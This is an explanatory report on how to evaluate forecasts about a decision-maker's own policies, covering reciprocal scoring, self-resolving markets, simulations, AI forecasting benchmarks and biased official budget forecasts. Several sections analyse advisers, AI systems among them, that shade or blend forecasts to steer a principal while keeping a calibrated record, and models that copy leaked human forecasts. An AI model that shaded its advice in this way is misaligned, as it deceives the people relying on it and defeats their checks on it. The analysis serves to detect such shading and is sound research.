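In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. They reason that someone who expects the other team to work carefully will do best by working carefully too.

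Forecasters can also do well with other strategies. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They might all say zero to save effort, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious research. In each case, nobody can gain by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues show that only the carefully researched answer remains if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer. The second condition excludes the disagreements that often make a policy question hard.

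The method also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that the whole team will miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help with information that only one person could have, such as a civil servant's knowledge of an unpublished plan.

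In an experiment with 1,284 online participants, some were told that their forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, some that they would be scored against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and some that they would not be scored. They forecast ten quantities, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. The two scored groups made about equally accurate best guesses, and both did better than the unscored group. When the comparison included the participants' full ranges of uncertainty, those scored against the outcomes did slightly better than those scored against the panel. A panel of superforecasters could be expected to do well on these questions, so the experiment gives little evidence about questions on which the panel itself is biased.

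Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions that would never resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, as things stood and under each of 13 policies. They had to assume that each policy would take effect immediately with everything else unchanged. This assumption guarded against decision selection bias, since governments were more likely to impose a mask mandate in a severe epidemic.

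The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast for deaths without a new policy was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. If the other team's median was also near 280,000, a forecaster who gave that number would have received almost no penalty under reciprocal scoring, despite being about 99,000 deaths too low. This one miss shows how a group can agree on a number far from the outcome, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters were overconfident, because the actual figure was near the 75th percentile of the forecasts.

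The teams' agreement also could not show whether they had ranked the policies correctly. They expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues point out that the orders in those studies were often less strict than the one the forecasters were asked about, and that later research supported other parts of the ranking. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

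Betting markets can use agreement in a similar way. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that may close at random after any forecast and pays nearly all the traders according to how well they predicted the final one. If a trader forecasts p and the final forecast is r, the trader's loss is

Loss = −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

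This is the logarithmic score with r in place of the outcome. A trader minimises the expected loss by forecasting the average value they expect r to take. Suppose a trader gives A a 30% chance and expects a better-informed trader to make the last forecast, which will be 60% one time in four and 20% otherwise. The average is 30%, so the trader does best by reporting their true belief. But if the trader expects the last forecast to be 10 points too low on average, their best forecast is 20%, even though they still believe the chance is 30%.

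An ordinary betting market could also settle its bets at its own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to reward forecasts without an outcome, finds no good reason to expect this to work, because such a market would be a bubble, with nothing outside it to give the bets a value. The review also rejects one apparent success, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled the bets at the final prices because the replications took so long, but the traders had expected the actual results to decide them.

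If everyone else wrongly gives A a 20% chance, these methods penalise the one adviser who knows better. Under squared-error reciprocal scoring, an honest forecast of 50% would lose 0.09 and a false forecast of 20% would lose nothing. The same problem can arise when a principal uses people to check an AI system. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that a language model may have seen human forecasts in its training data or through a search engine. Its agreement with a panel of experts may then mean only that it copied them.

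### Forecasting a clue

The principal may be able to observe something related to an option's success without taking the option. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) suppose that she has a private clue about one option. Her advisers forecast the clue, and she scores their forecasts against it. Because her choice doesn't affect the clue, she can always take the option that looks best without giving the advisers a reason to steer her.

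In their simulations, the clue is favourable two-thirds of the time if the option would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. An adviser who gives the option a chance q of success should therefore give a favourable clue a chance of

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3

If the clue concerns A, an honest adviser will say 50%, while one who wants the principal to believe that A has a 20% chance must say 40%. This lie worsens the adviser's expected Brier score by 0.01, compared with 0.09 if the principal could observe A's actual result. The clue therefore gives the adviser an incentive to be honest, but a weak one. The principal would need about 400 such clues before the gap between an honest and a dishonest adviser's average scores reached twice its standard error, compared with about 45 actual results.

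In the simulations, the advisers and the principal learned to choose almost as well as a calculation that combined everyone's information, but each clue's errors were independent of the others'. If the mayor and her adviser instead both rely on the same faulty traffic study, the adviser gets the best score by predicting what that study led her to believe. A clue also gives no evidence about unrelated effects. A survey of drivers may indicate how many would avoid a congestion charge, but not whether the roadside cameras will work.

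A principal who lacks such a clue could pay one adviser a share of the results for an honest one, then ask the other advisers to forecast it. Wang and Pfeiffer also suggest getting a clue from each of two people and rewarding them when they agree, but deducting from the reward if they tend to agree regardless of the case. Both versions fail if the people supplying the clues collude with the forecasters.

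*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a collection of evidence to settle bets. Traders submit evidence along with their forecasts, and once there are enough items, the market picks the winning answer at random, with better odds for answers that more items support. At one setting, an answer supported by 60% of the items would beat a rival supported by 40% about 88% of the time. The paper's main example is a bet on which language model is better at a task, where each item is a test question. The principal can inspect the evidence, which makes the result easier to challenge than a consensus of opinions. But for a rejected policy, the evidence can only be indirect, and the market would reward traders for predicting which answer the evidence favored even if all of it was misleading.

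### Trials that include every option

A principal who can divide people or places into groups may be able to test an option before deciding whether to reject it. In a randomised trial, she assigns the options at random and observes the average result of each. If the advisers make their forecasts before the trial, she can score all of them, including those for the option she later rejects.

Suppose A and B are medical treatments and she gives each to 100 patients. If 50 patients recover with A, the estimated squared error of the 20% forecast for A is 0.09 minus 0.0025 for chance variation, or about 0.0875. The trial would reveal an error, whether honest or deliberate, that a hundred decisions in favour of B would have left hidden.

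A trial can settle only forecasts about what it tested. A mayor could randomly choose 1,000 drivers, charge them for entering the city centre and count how many trips they gave up. That would test a forecast of how drivers respond to a charge, but removing a few hundred cars would hardly change the average speed. If she charged everyone, traffic might speed up enough to bring back some drivers who had given up their trips. A forecast for the whole city could therefore be wrong even if the trial confirmed every forecast about individual drivers.

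Old trials are a quick way to test an AI adviser, provided it doesn't already know the results. Paleka and colleagues found that this is hard to guarantee for past events in general. Search engines restricted to earlier dates sometimes returned pages containing later information. One version of GPT-4o had a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. When told that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, though it may have guessed. Trials with unpublished results make a safer test. People can also learn the results of old trials, but it is easier to ask them whether they have.

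### Worlds that can be run again

In a computer simulation, an evaluator can save the simulation's state, try one option, then return to that state and try another. The US intelligence research agency IARPA used simulations this way in its FOCUS programme. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* defines a counterfactual forecast as a statement about what would have happened in different circumstances. Intelligence analysts make such forecasts whenever they conclude that a different method would have prevented a past failure.

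IARPA says that hundreds of people in its FOCUS programme made predictions about complex simulations, because nobody can rerun history. It also says the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures, and a limited search found none elsewhere. Some forecasters in the Covid-19 policy exercise may have come from FOCUS, since Karger and colleagues recruited people who had excelled there or in other forecasting exercises.

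*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI models' forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A model reads a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts what will happen later. For some questions, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and continue playing from there. They can then score a forecast of the change's effects, even though the original game continued without that change.

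The experiments so far have tested two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and giving it 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison made forecasts closer to the results of the altered game when given information about the change. The average gain was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. The models could therefore make some use of the information about each change.

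A separate check gives less reason for confidence. The model Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change itself, not just to the word "if". They describe the tests of both changes as demonstrations, too small for a full assessment.

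Simulations could also remove the luck from scoring. Lee and colleagues suggest playing the same position many times with different random numbers and comparing each forecast with how often the event happens. The evaluator would then come close to observing the event's true probability.

It is less clear what this would show about advice on real decisions. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer-controlled opponents follow them and don't read the forecasts. An adviser who misunderstands how councillors or drivers behave could still do well in the game. The game's rankings of models correlate only moderately (0.43) with their rankings on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. The mismatch may reflect differences between the tasks as well as noise in either test.

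Other recent benchmarks use the word "counterfactual" in a different sense. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) takes real events, such as a dispute over US tariffs, and changes the names and dates so that a language model can't recognise them. It then scores the model's forecasts against what actually happened. The renaming helps to separate forecasting from memory, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can predict what would have followed a different decision.

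In *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do ask about events that didn't happen, such as how a football final would affect traffic. They have no actual traffic figures for those cases, so they measure whether a forecast fits both the earlier traffic pattern and the description of the event. A forecast could meet this standard even if it showed a plausible surge in traffic twice as large as the real one would have been. Of these three benchmarks, only ForecastBench-Sim scores forecasts against the results of an option not taken in the original world.

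### Scenarios that came close to reality

Some forecasters describe several possible futures and project what would happen in each. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of such projections. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two uncertain factors. For example, vaccination could be high or low, and a variant of the virus could be more infectious or less infectious. Four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths in each scenario, and the Hub combined their results.

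A bad projection may mean that the model was wrong or that the world didn't follow the scenario. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023). They excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they compared the scenarios with data on vaccination and variants and kept those closest to what had happened. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

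Within that 31%, the Hub's 95% ranges contained the actual figure about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. Combining the models helped a great deal, but the Hub was overconfident even when its assumptions were roughly right. Some of the misses may also have come from remaining differences between the scenarios and reality. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them.

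The other 69% of the projections remain untested, as does the difference between any two scenarios, which is often what a government wants to know. Suppose regulators authorise a vaccine for children and hospital admissions follow the projection for that scenario. The modellers could still have been badly wrong about admissions without the vaccine, and so about how many the vaccine prevented.

The evaluation was also least informative about the decisions governments controlled most directly. Three of the published rounds included scenarios for public health restrictions, but Howerton and colleagues could not assess whether the actual restrictions fell within the range those scenarios assumed. They could check the vaccination assumptions in the same rounds because health authorities had counted the doses.

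## What a record on neutral questions can prove

A decision-maker who cannot test forecasts about her own policies usually relies instead on the adviser's record on other questions. The mayor's adviser has a good record on several hundred elections, commodity prices and storms. These were neutral questions, because neither the adviser nor the mayor could noticeably affect the answers. How her congestion charge will affect traffic is an own-policy question. If she trusts the traffic forecast because of the record, she assumes that both come from the same skill, that the adviser has no more reason to mislead her about the charge than about storms, and that the two sets of questions are alike in anything else that affects accuracy.

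An adviser can predict events very well from patterns that reveal nothing about causes. Suppose every congested city has a congestion charge, which has raised its average traffic speed from 15 to 18 kilometres an hour. Quieter cities have no charge and average 25. An adviser who knows only these two averages, 18 with a charge and 25 without, will forecast traffic accurately in all of the cities. But it will tell the mayor of a quiet city that a charge would slow her traffic by 7 kilometres an hour, when a charge would speed it up. Hundreds more forecasts about the same cities would not reveal the mistake, because none would concern a city that changes its policy.

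An adviser's motives can also change when the question is about the mayor's own choices. A consultant gains nothing by misreporting the chance of rain, but may want the contract to run the charge. An official may want to please the mayor. Even an adviser who cares only about scoring well can sometimes get a better score by steering the mayor towards the more predictable option.

Tournament questions also differ in kind from the mayor's. In a master class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that tournament questions "have to be micro" because they must be rigorously resolvable. The mayor wants to know whether the charge is worth its cost, while a tournament could ask whether the average speed on a particular road will exceed 20 kilometres an hour in December.

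### Two hundred neutral forecasts and twenty-four others

Suppose 70% of advisers are honest on every question. The other 30% are honest on neutral questions but shade their forecasts on own-policy questions, telling the mayor 80% when the chance is 60%. Both types are equally skilled. The mayor looks at an adviser's record on 200 neutral questions, and L is the probability that an adviser of either type would have produced it. By Bayes' rule,

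P(shades | record) = 0.3L / (0.3L + 0.7L) = 0.3

L cancels, so the probability stays at 30% however good the record is. It would still be 30% after 2,000 questions.

She can learn a great deal about the adviser's competence from the same record. If the adviser gave 80% to all 200 events and 160 of them happened, she can dismiss the idea that such events happen 60% of the time. At that rate she would have expected about 120, and 160 is nearly six standard errors higher.

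To find out whether the adviser shades, she needs own-policy forecasts that resolve. If policies forecast at 80% really succeed 60% of the time, the standard error of the success rate over n policies is √(0.6 × 0.4/n). The gap of 0.2 equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.2² = 24

An honest adviser should have about 19 successes in 24, and one who shades forecasts should have about 14. Starting from 30%, the mayor should revise her estimate as follows.

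| Successes among 24 policies forecast at 80% | Chance that the adviser shades |
|---|---|
| 19 | 5% |
| 17 | 29% |
| 16 | 52% |
| 14 | 89% |

So even 24 forecasts can leave her no more certain than she was at the start. She learns much less from a single policy. A failure raises the chance that the adviser is shading his forecasts from 30% to 46%, and a success lowers it to 24%. If the adviser shades by 10 points instead of 20, she needs 84 forecasts instead of 24.

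Only adopted policies count, so many principals never accumulate enough scored forecasts. A mayor who introduces two large policies a year would need twelve years, and her adviser may not stay that long. The outcomes must also be independent. If the same local economy affects them all and each pair has a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of forecasts would provide no more evidence than ten independent ones.

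The adviser risks very little. Saying 80% when they believe 60% adds 0.04 to their expected Brier score on that question. Averaged over that question and 200 neutral ones, the increase is about 0.0002, too small for anyone to notice.

### Whether honesty carries over

In the calculation, both types of adviser were equally likely to have a good neutral record. But honesty may be a stable trait, and honest people may take more care over everything. Suppose 60% of honest advisers achieve a good neutral record but only 40% of shading ones do. The chance that this adviser shades then falls from 30% to 22%. This modest drop comes entirely from the assumed link between honesty and care.

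A good record could instead be evidence of shading, since an adviser who plans to profit from the mayor's trust has a reason to work hard on the neutral questions that earn it. If the two percentages were reversed, a good record would raise the chance of shading to 39%.

No study seems to have tested whether forecasters who are honest when they have nothing to gain from lying are also honest when they could gain from it. Neutral questions cannot settle this, because forecasters gain nothing by lying about them. A mayor who has seen an adviser give other decision-makers unwelcome forecasts, against its own interests, has better evidence of its honesty than any number of accurate weather forecasts would give her.

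### Calibrated forecasts from the dishonest and the ignorant

The test with 24 policies works only on an adviser whose shading spoils its calibration. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a clever adviser can shade its forecasts and stay calibrated. The paper considers an expert who knows the true probabilities, has her own aims and faces a decision-maker who believes any forecaster with a calibrated record.

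Suppose half the mayor's projects have an 80% chance of success and half have a 40% chance, and she goes ahead whenever the forecast is at least 60%. An honest adviser would get half the projects built. An adviser who wants them all built can say 60% every time. All the projects then go ahead, so every forecast resolves, and 60% of the projects succeed, as forecast. The mayor has built the half she would have rejected with honest advice, and she would not discover this even after another thousand forecasts.

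The paper proves that when the process producing the outcomes is stable over time, an expert can pass the test with any set of forecasts made by blending her true ones, which keeps their average the same and doesn't increase their spread. If half her true forecasts are 80% and half are 40%, for example, she can blend them completely by saying 60% every time. The mayor can guard against this by checking discrimination as well as calibration. If the adviser separates likely from unlikely events on neutral questions but rates all her own projects about the same, the mayor should ask why.

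An adviser can also be calibrated without knowing anything. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) traces the problem to A. P. Dawid, who proposed calibration as a way to test weather forecasters. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra then showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass the test.

The charlatan needs only his past forecasts, their outcomes and a source of random numbers. Suppose it has rained on 36% of the days when he said 30%, and on 36% of the days when he said 40%. Today he picks one of these two forecasts at random. If it rains, picking 40% improves his record at 40%, while picking 30% worsens his record at 30%. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. If he picks with the right odds, the expected change in his overall error is close to zero whether or not it rains. His overall error therefore grows much more slowly than the number of days, and the frequency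 of rain at each forecast level approaches the forecast. This works even if someone chooses the weather to spoil his record, as long as that person cannot predict the random pick. The algorithm that Perdomo used for forecasts that change their own outcomes uses the same idea.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which calibration favours the less useful forecast. Of 100 cardinals, one will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win rather than 10%, and none of the other 95 cardinals wins rather than 0.5%. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, at 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other, because it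 also rewards discrimination.

An ignorant adviser is easier to detect when there is a second adviser to compare. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* describes a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. On the days when one adviser says 80% and the other says 30%, the frequency of rain can match only one of them. An adviser who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, and an ignorant adviser tested alongside one fails except in unusual cases. The proof requires an endless series of forecasts, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a mayor with a few policies, though the mayor can still compare advisers this way.

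### How far skill carries over

There is good evidence that some forecasting skill is general. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a tournament on long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters' skill apparently made up for their lack of specialist knowledge, although equal accuracy does not show that either group did well.

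Some habits of good forecasters have little to do with subject matter. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* lists frequent small updates, fine distinctions between probabilities, and logical coherence among the best predictors of accuracy. It still recommends searching for predictors that hold across different domains.

AI systems can learn some of these habits. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news reports and tested it on later events from different news sources. It matched much larger models, and its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to the training questions.

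Skill can also fail to carry over between questions that seem much more alike. During the first year of Covid-19, researchers repeatedly surveyed experts about the epidemic in the United States. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the typical expert beat an unskilled forecaster in all five surveys that asked about deaths by the end of 2020. When forecasting new cases in the coming week, the typical expert did worse than an unskilled forecaster in the first five surveys, then better in seven of the last eight. A government that had checked only the death forecasts would have trusted the early case forecasts too much.

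Familiarity with a subject can make forecasts more hopeful without making them more accurate. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared forecasts about studies in a researcher's own area with forecasts about other cancer studies. Researchers put the chance of success at 75% or higher in 63% of forecasts in their own area and 51% of the others. Their Brier scores were 0.09 worse in their own area, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no difference. The researchers were not judging their own decisions, so the study is only indirect evidence about advisers forecasting a policy they helped design.

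Good general forecasters have repeatedly done badly on AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, during the year. Some experts deny that this shows a special weakness in forecasting AI, because advances in AI tend to happen together and several years of underestimates may amount to one large mistake. Errors in forecasts about a mayor's policies could be related in the same way if the policies all depended on one local economy.

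None of these studies tests the step from predicting events to predicting the effects of actions. Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) recounts that the experts were overconfident, struggled to beat simple statistical models, and tended to reason in self-serving ways about what would have happened otherwise. An adviser who excuses past advice in this way will learn little from it. IARPA says that before its FOCUS programme, nobody had systematically studied how to improve counterfactual reasoning.

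For AI systems, the nearest tests, such as the Freeciv experiments, are discouraging but small. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on 40 policies from 11 countries whose effects researchers had already measured, and found that the models' performance depended on how intuitive the true effect was. This matters because a mayor most needs advice when a policy's effect is counterintuitive. Differences between the cases accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the paper's statistical model, so a good average is weak evidence that a model will be right about the next policy.

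### The records of AI forecasters in late 2026

AI forecasters improved quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best language model a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, and projected parity in late 2026. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. AI systems likely reached parity on ForecastBench in July and took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September, as the Hindustan Times reports. Telling the Future calls such tournament wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, but they leave little doubt that the best systems are competent on questions of this kind.

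Few of those questions resemble the mayor's. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions from 2024. Half came from one database of armed conflicts, 18% from share prices, economic statistics and other regular data, and 32% from prediction platforms. Only 335 questions, or 5%, concerned politics and governance.

On the platform questions, an AI can also borrow other people's judgement. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number tested. Matching a good market is useful, but an adviser is unlikely to have a market on the mayor's charge to match.

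The accuracy of a forecast can also depend on public discussion. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 resolved betting markets and let nine language models search only Reddit posts written before a cutoff date. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight models. It helped where people had already discussed what decided the event and hurt where they had only speculated. An adviser on an untried local policy may find little except speculation.

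A principal who hires the top entrant in a contest may also be hiring a lucky gambler. Suppose every question depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes that one party will win scores either 0 or 1. If there are gamblers on both sides, one of them always comes first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the leader of a large field is therefore likely to be less skilled than its score suggests.

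Some benchmarks include policy questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions that AI agents wrote and resolved, about 35% of them on regulation and government policy. The best model scored 0.134 (lower is better), well ahead of the 0.207 it would have scored by always forecasting the overall frequency. But the examples are about what institutions will do, such as whether American regulators will approve an eye drug by December. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". An adviser who knew this pattern could do well on those questions without knowing what any of the plans would achieve.

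Bosse and colleagues list questions of the form "If policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" as a promising direction for future work. They work at FutureSearch, which already sells such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its system forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent, but coherence does not show that either forecast is accurate. Clients are buying forecasts without that evidence. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, supplies a large American firm with scenarios for regulation in the firm's sector and has worked for the British government.

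### What would make a record more informative

The mayor could start by asking her adviser for forecasts about other cities' congestion charges. These questions are neutral for both of them but still require the adviser to predict what a policy does. Forecasts of trial results serve the same purpose. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) shows the promise and difficulty of such tests. It asked language models and twelve people how activity on a fact-checking system run by the Chinese social network Weibo would change after new policies, and compared their answers with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without those policies. Its 40 questions concerned only five policy events, so they provide much less information than questions about 40 separate policies would. Any error in the statistical estimate also becomes an error in the answer key.

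To test the adviser's motive, she could ask about the same policy twice, once as her own and once as another city's. If the adviser gives the charge 60% as the other city's policy and 80% as hers, she knows the forecast is shaded before the outcome is known. A human adviser would remember the first answer, but developers can wipe an AI system's memory and ask again. The system might still recognise the city from the details, and two identical answers could both be wrong.

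An AI adviser that serves many decision-makers could also build a record of forecasts about the policies they adopt much faster than a human could. If 24 cities each adopt one policy on the same system's advice, together they could complete a test in one year that would take a single mayor twelve years. The cities would all need to use the same version, and a national recession could still affect all their results at once.

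A pooled record is useful only if it is complete, because an adviser with 40 resolved forecasts could otherwise publish only the best 24. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents submit a coded fingerprint of each forecast to a public blockchain before a deadline and reveal the forecast afterwards, so they cannot change it between the two steps. For own-policy questions, the register should include the forecasts for rejected options, so that a principal can see how many forecasts were never tested.

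The record should also show how much the adviser adds to information the principal could get for free. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov score each agent by how much its Brier score improves on the market's. They calculate that detecting a true advantage of 0.02 with 80% reliability takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. A record of 200 neutral questions can therefore rule out gross incompetence but often cannot show which of two good advisers is better.

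When there is no time to build a record, a principal can learn something from the terms an adviser will accept. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that a contract whose payment depends on the outcome can be worth accepting for an expert who is able to gather information before forecasting, but not for a charlatan. However, the contract only screens for knowledge, so an expert who wants the mayor to introduce the charge may accept it as readily as one who doesn't care.

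## How advisers have forecast their principals' own policies

A mayor who introduces two large policies a year would need twelve years to test her adviser's forecasts about them. Finance ministries, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), transport planners and central banks have made such forecasts for decades, and the outcomes of most are now known. Each forecaster either works for the body whose policy it forecasts or wants the policy to go ahead.

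### Government budgets

When a government proposes a budget, it usually publishes forecasts of economic growth and of its own budget balance over the next few years. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared such forecasts with the outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so for years further ahead.

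| Years ahead | Budget balance: average overestimate (% of GDP) | Growth: average overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When growth fell one point short of the forecast, the budget balance fell about half a point short. Errors in the growth forecasts therefore account for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points by which three-year forecasts overstated the budget balance.

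British and American budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. This was roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits, so their governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear. Forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic.

Even a large bias is hard to detect in one country's record. Three-year budget forecasts typically missed by about 3% of GDP in either direction, so a country with the average bias of 1.5% would need about 16 independent forecasts before the bias reached twice its standard error. Governments make one such forecast a year, and successive forecasts overlap, so this would take more than 16 years.

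Bad luck could explain some of the optimism. Many of the European three-year figures run only from 2001 to 2009, so the recession at the end of that period could have made many finance ministries look biased at once. Comparing official forecasters with others who faced the same luck but had less at stake helps test this explanation. Frankel cites a study in which the Japanese government's growth forecasts, made 16 months ahead, were 0.7 percentage points too high on average and significantly less accurate than private ones. Another study found the White House budget office less accurate on growth, inflation and unemployment than the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office.

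The bias was also larger in booms. Each percentage point by which output exceeded its long-run trend added about 0.3 points to the three-year budget bias. But forecasts were too optimistic in deep slumps as well. Frankel's explanation is that it is hard to tell at such times whether a boom or slump will last, so officials can assume that booms are permanent and slumps temporary.

Better evidence of a motive comes from the euro area, whose rules limit budget deficits to 3% of GDP. Governments subject to the rules were about 0.9 points more optimistic than others in their budget forecasts two years ahead, although the differences at one and three years were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the extra optimism appeared in booms. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries continued to forecast deficits below 3% even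 when their actual deficits were above it. A finance minister who has to promise a deficit below 3% can cut spending or raise the growth forecast, and raising the forecast has no consequences until the actual figures are published.

Frankel found no excess optimism in countries' budget forecasts for the five years before they joined the euro, when admission depended on their actual deficits, though their growth forecasts were too high. Incentives can also produce pessimism. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s but overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target.

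An official forecast may also be a target rather than a prediction. Frankel notes that budget writers may know that spending will slip but publish an ambitious figure anyway in the hope of a better result. Scoring such a figure as a forecast measures how far the government fell short of its target.

A budget forecast can contribute to its own error. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. Frankel considers the forecast a major factor in persuading Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and spending increases, and the ten-year outlook soon swung to a deficit of $5 trillion. The forecast caused part of that gap, because a government that expects a surplus is more willing to spend it. The average biases in the table combine such effects with ordinary errors.

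### Independent fiscal councils

Frankel recommends taking forecasts out of politicians' hands, as Chile has done. Under a rule introduced in 2000, the Chilean government can exceed its deficit target only if output is below its long-run trend or the price of copper is below its ten-year trend. Two panels of experts make these judgements. Chile's forecasts one year ahead were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget. But the budget figure covers 1977 to 2009, mostly before the rule, so it cannot show that the panels caused the pessimism.

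Many countries have since set up fiscal councils, public bodies that prepare or check the government's forecasts. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 in operation at the end of 2024. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) reports tentative evidence that forecasts are more accurate in countries with a council. That could be because governments that take forecasting seriously are more likely to create a council.

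Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off?*, try to rule this out with data on 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. They compare countries whose councils started work in different years. If a country's errors shrink after its council starts, relative to those of countries still without one, the council is a likely cause. Errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts after four to five.

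A ministry's forecast errors can shrink while its optimism stays the same. Suppose its growth forecast is 3 points too high one year and 1 point too low the next. The average size of its errors is 2 points, and its bias is 1 point upward. If, with a council's help, its next two forecasts are 1.5 and 0.5 points too high, the average size of the errors falls to 1 point, but the bias is unchanged.

Reform may also replace optimism with pessimism. The European Union revised its budget rules in the early 2010s, partly to improve official forecasts. *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (2020) finds that growth forecasts under the new rules were too pessimistic, and suggests that obstacles to fiscal councils' work may have contributed. Ministers may also have preferred low forecasts because they expected blame for missing them. Some countries seem to have avoided both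 problems. The Council of the EU reports that Austria's fiscal council checked official forecasts from 2005 to 2023 and found no systematic bias.

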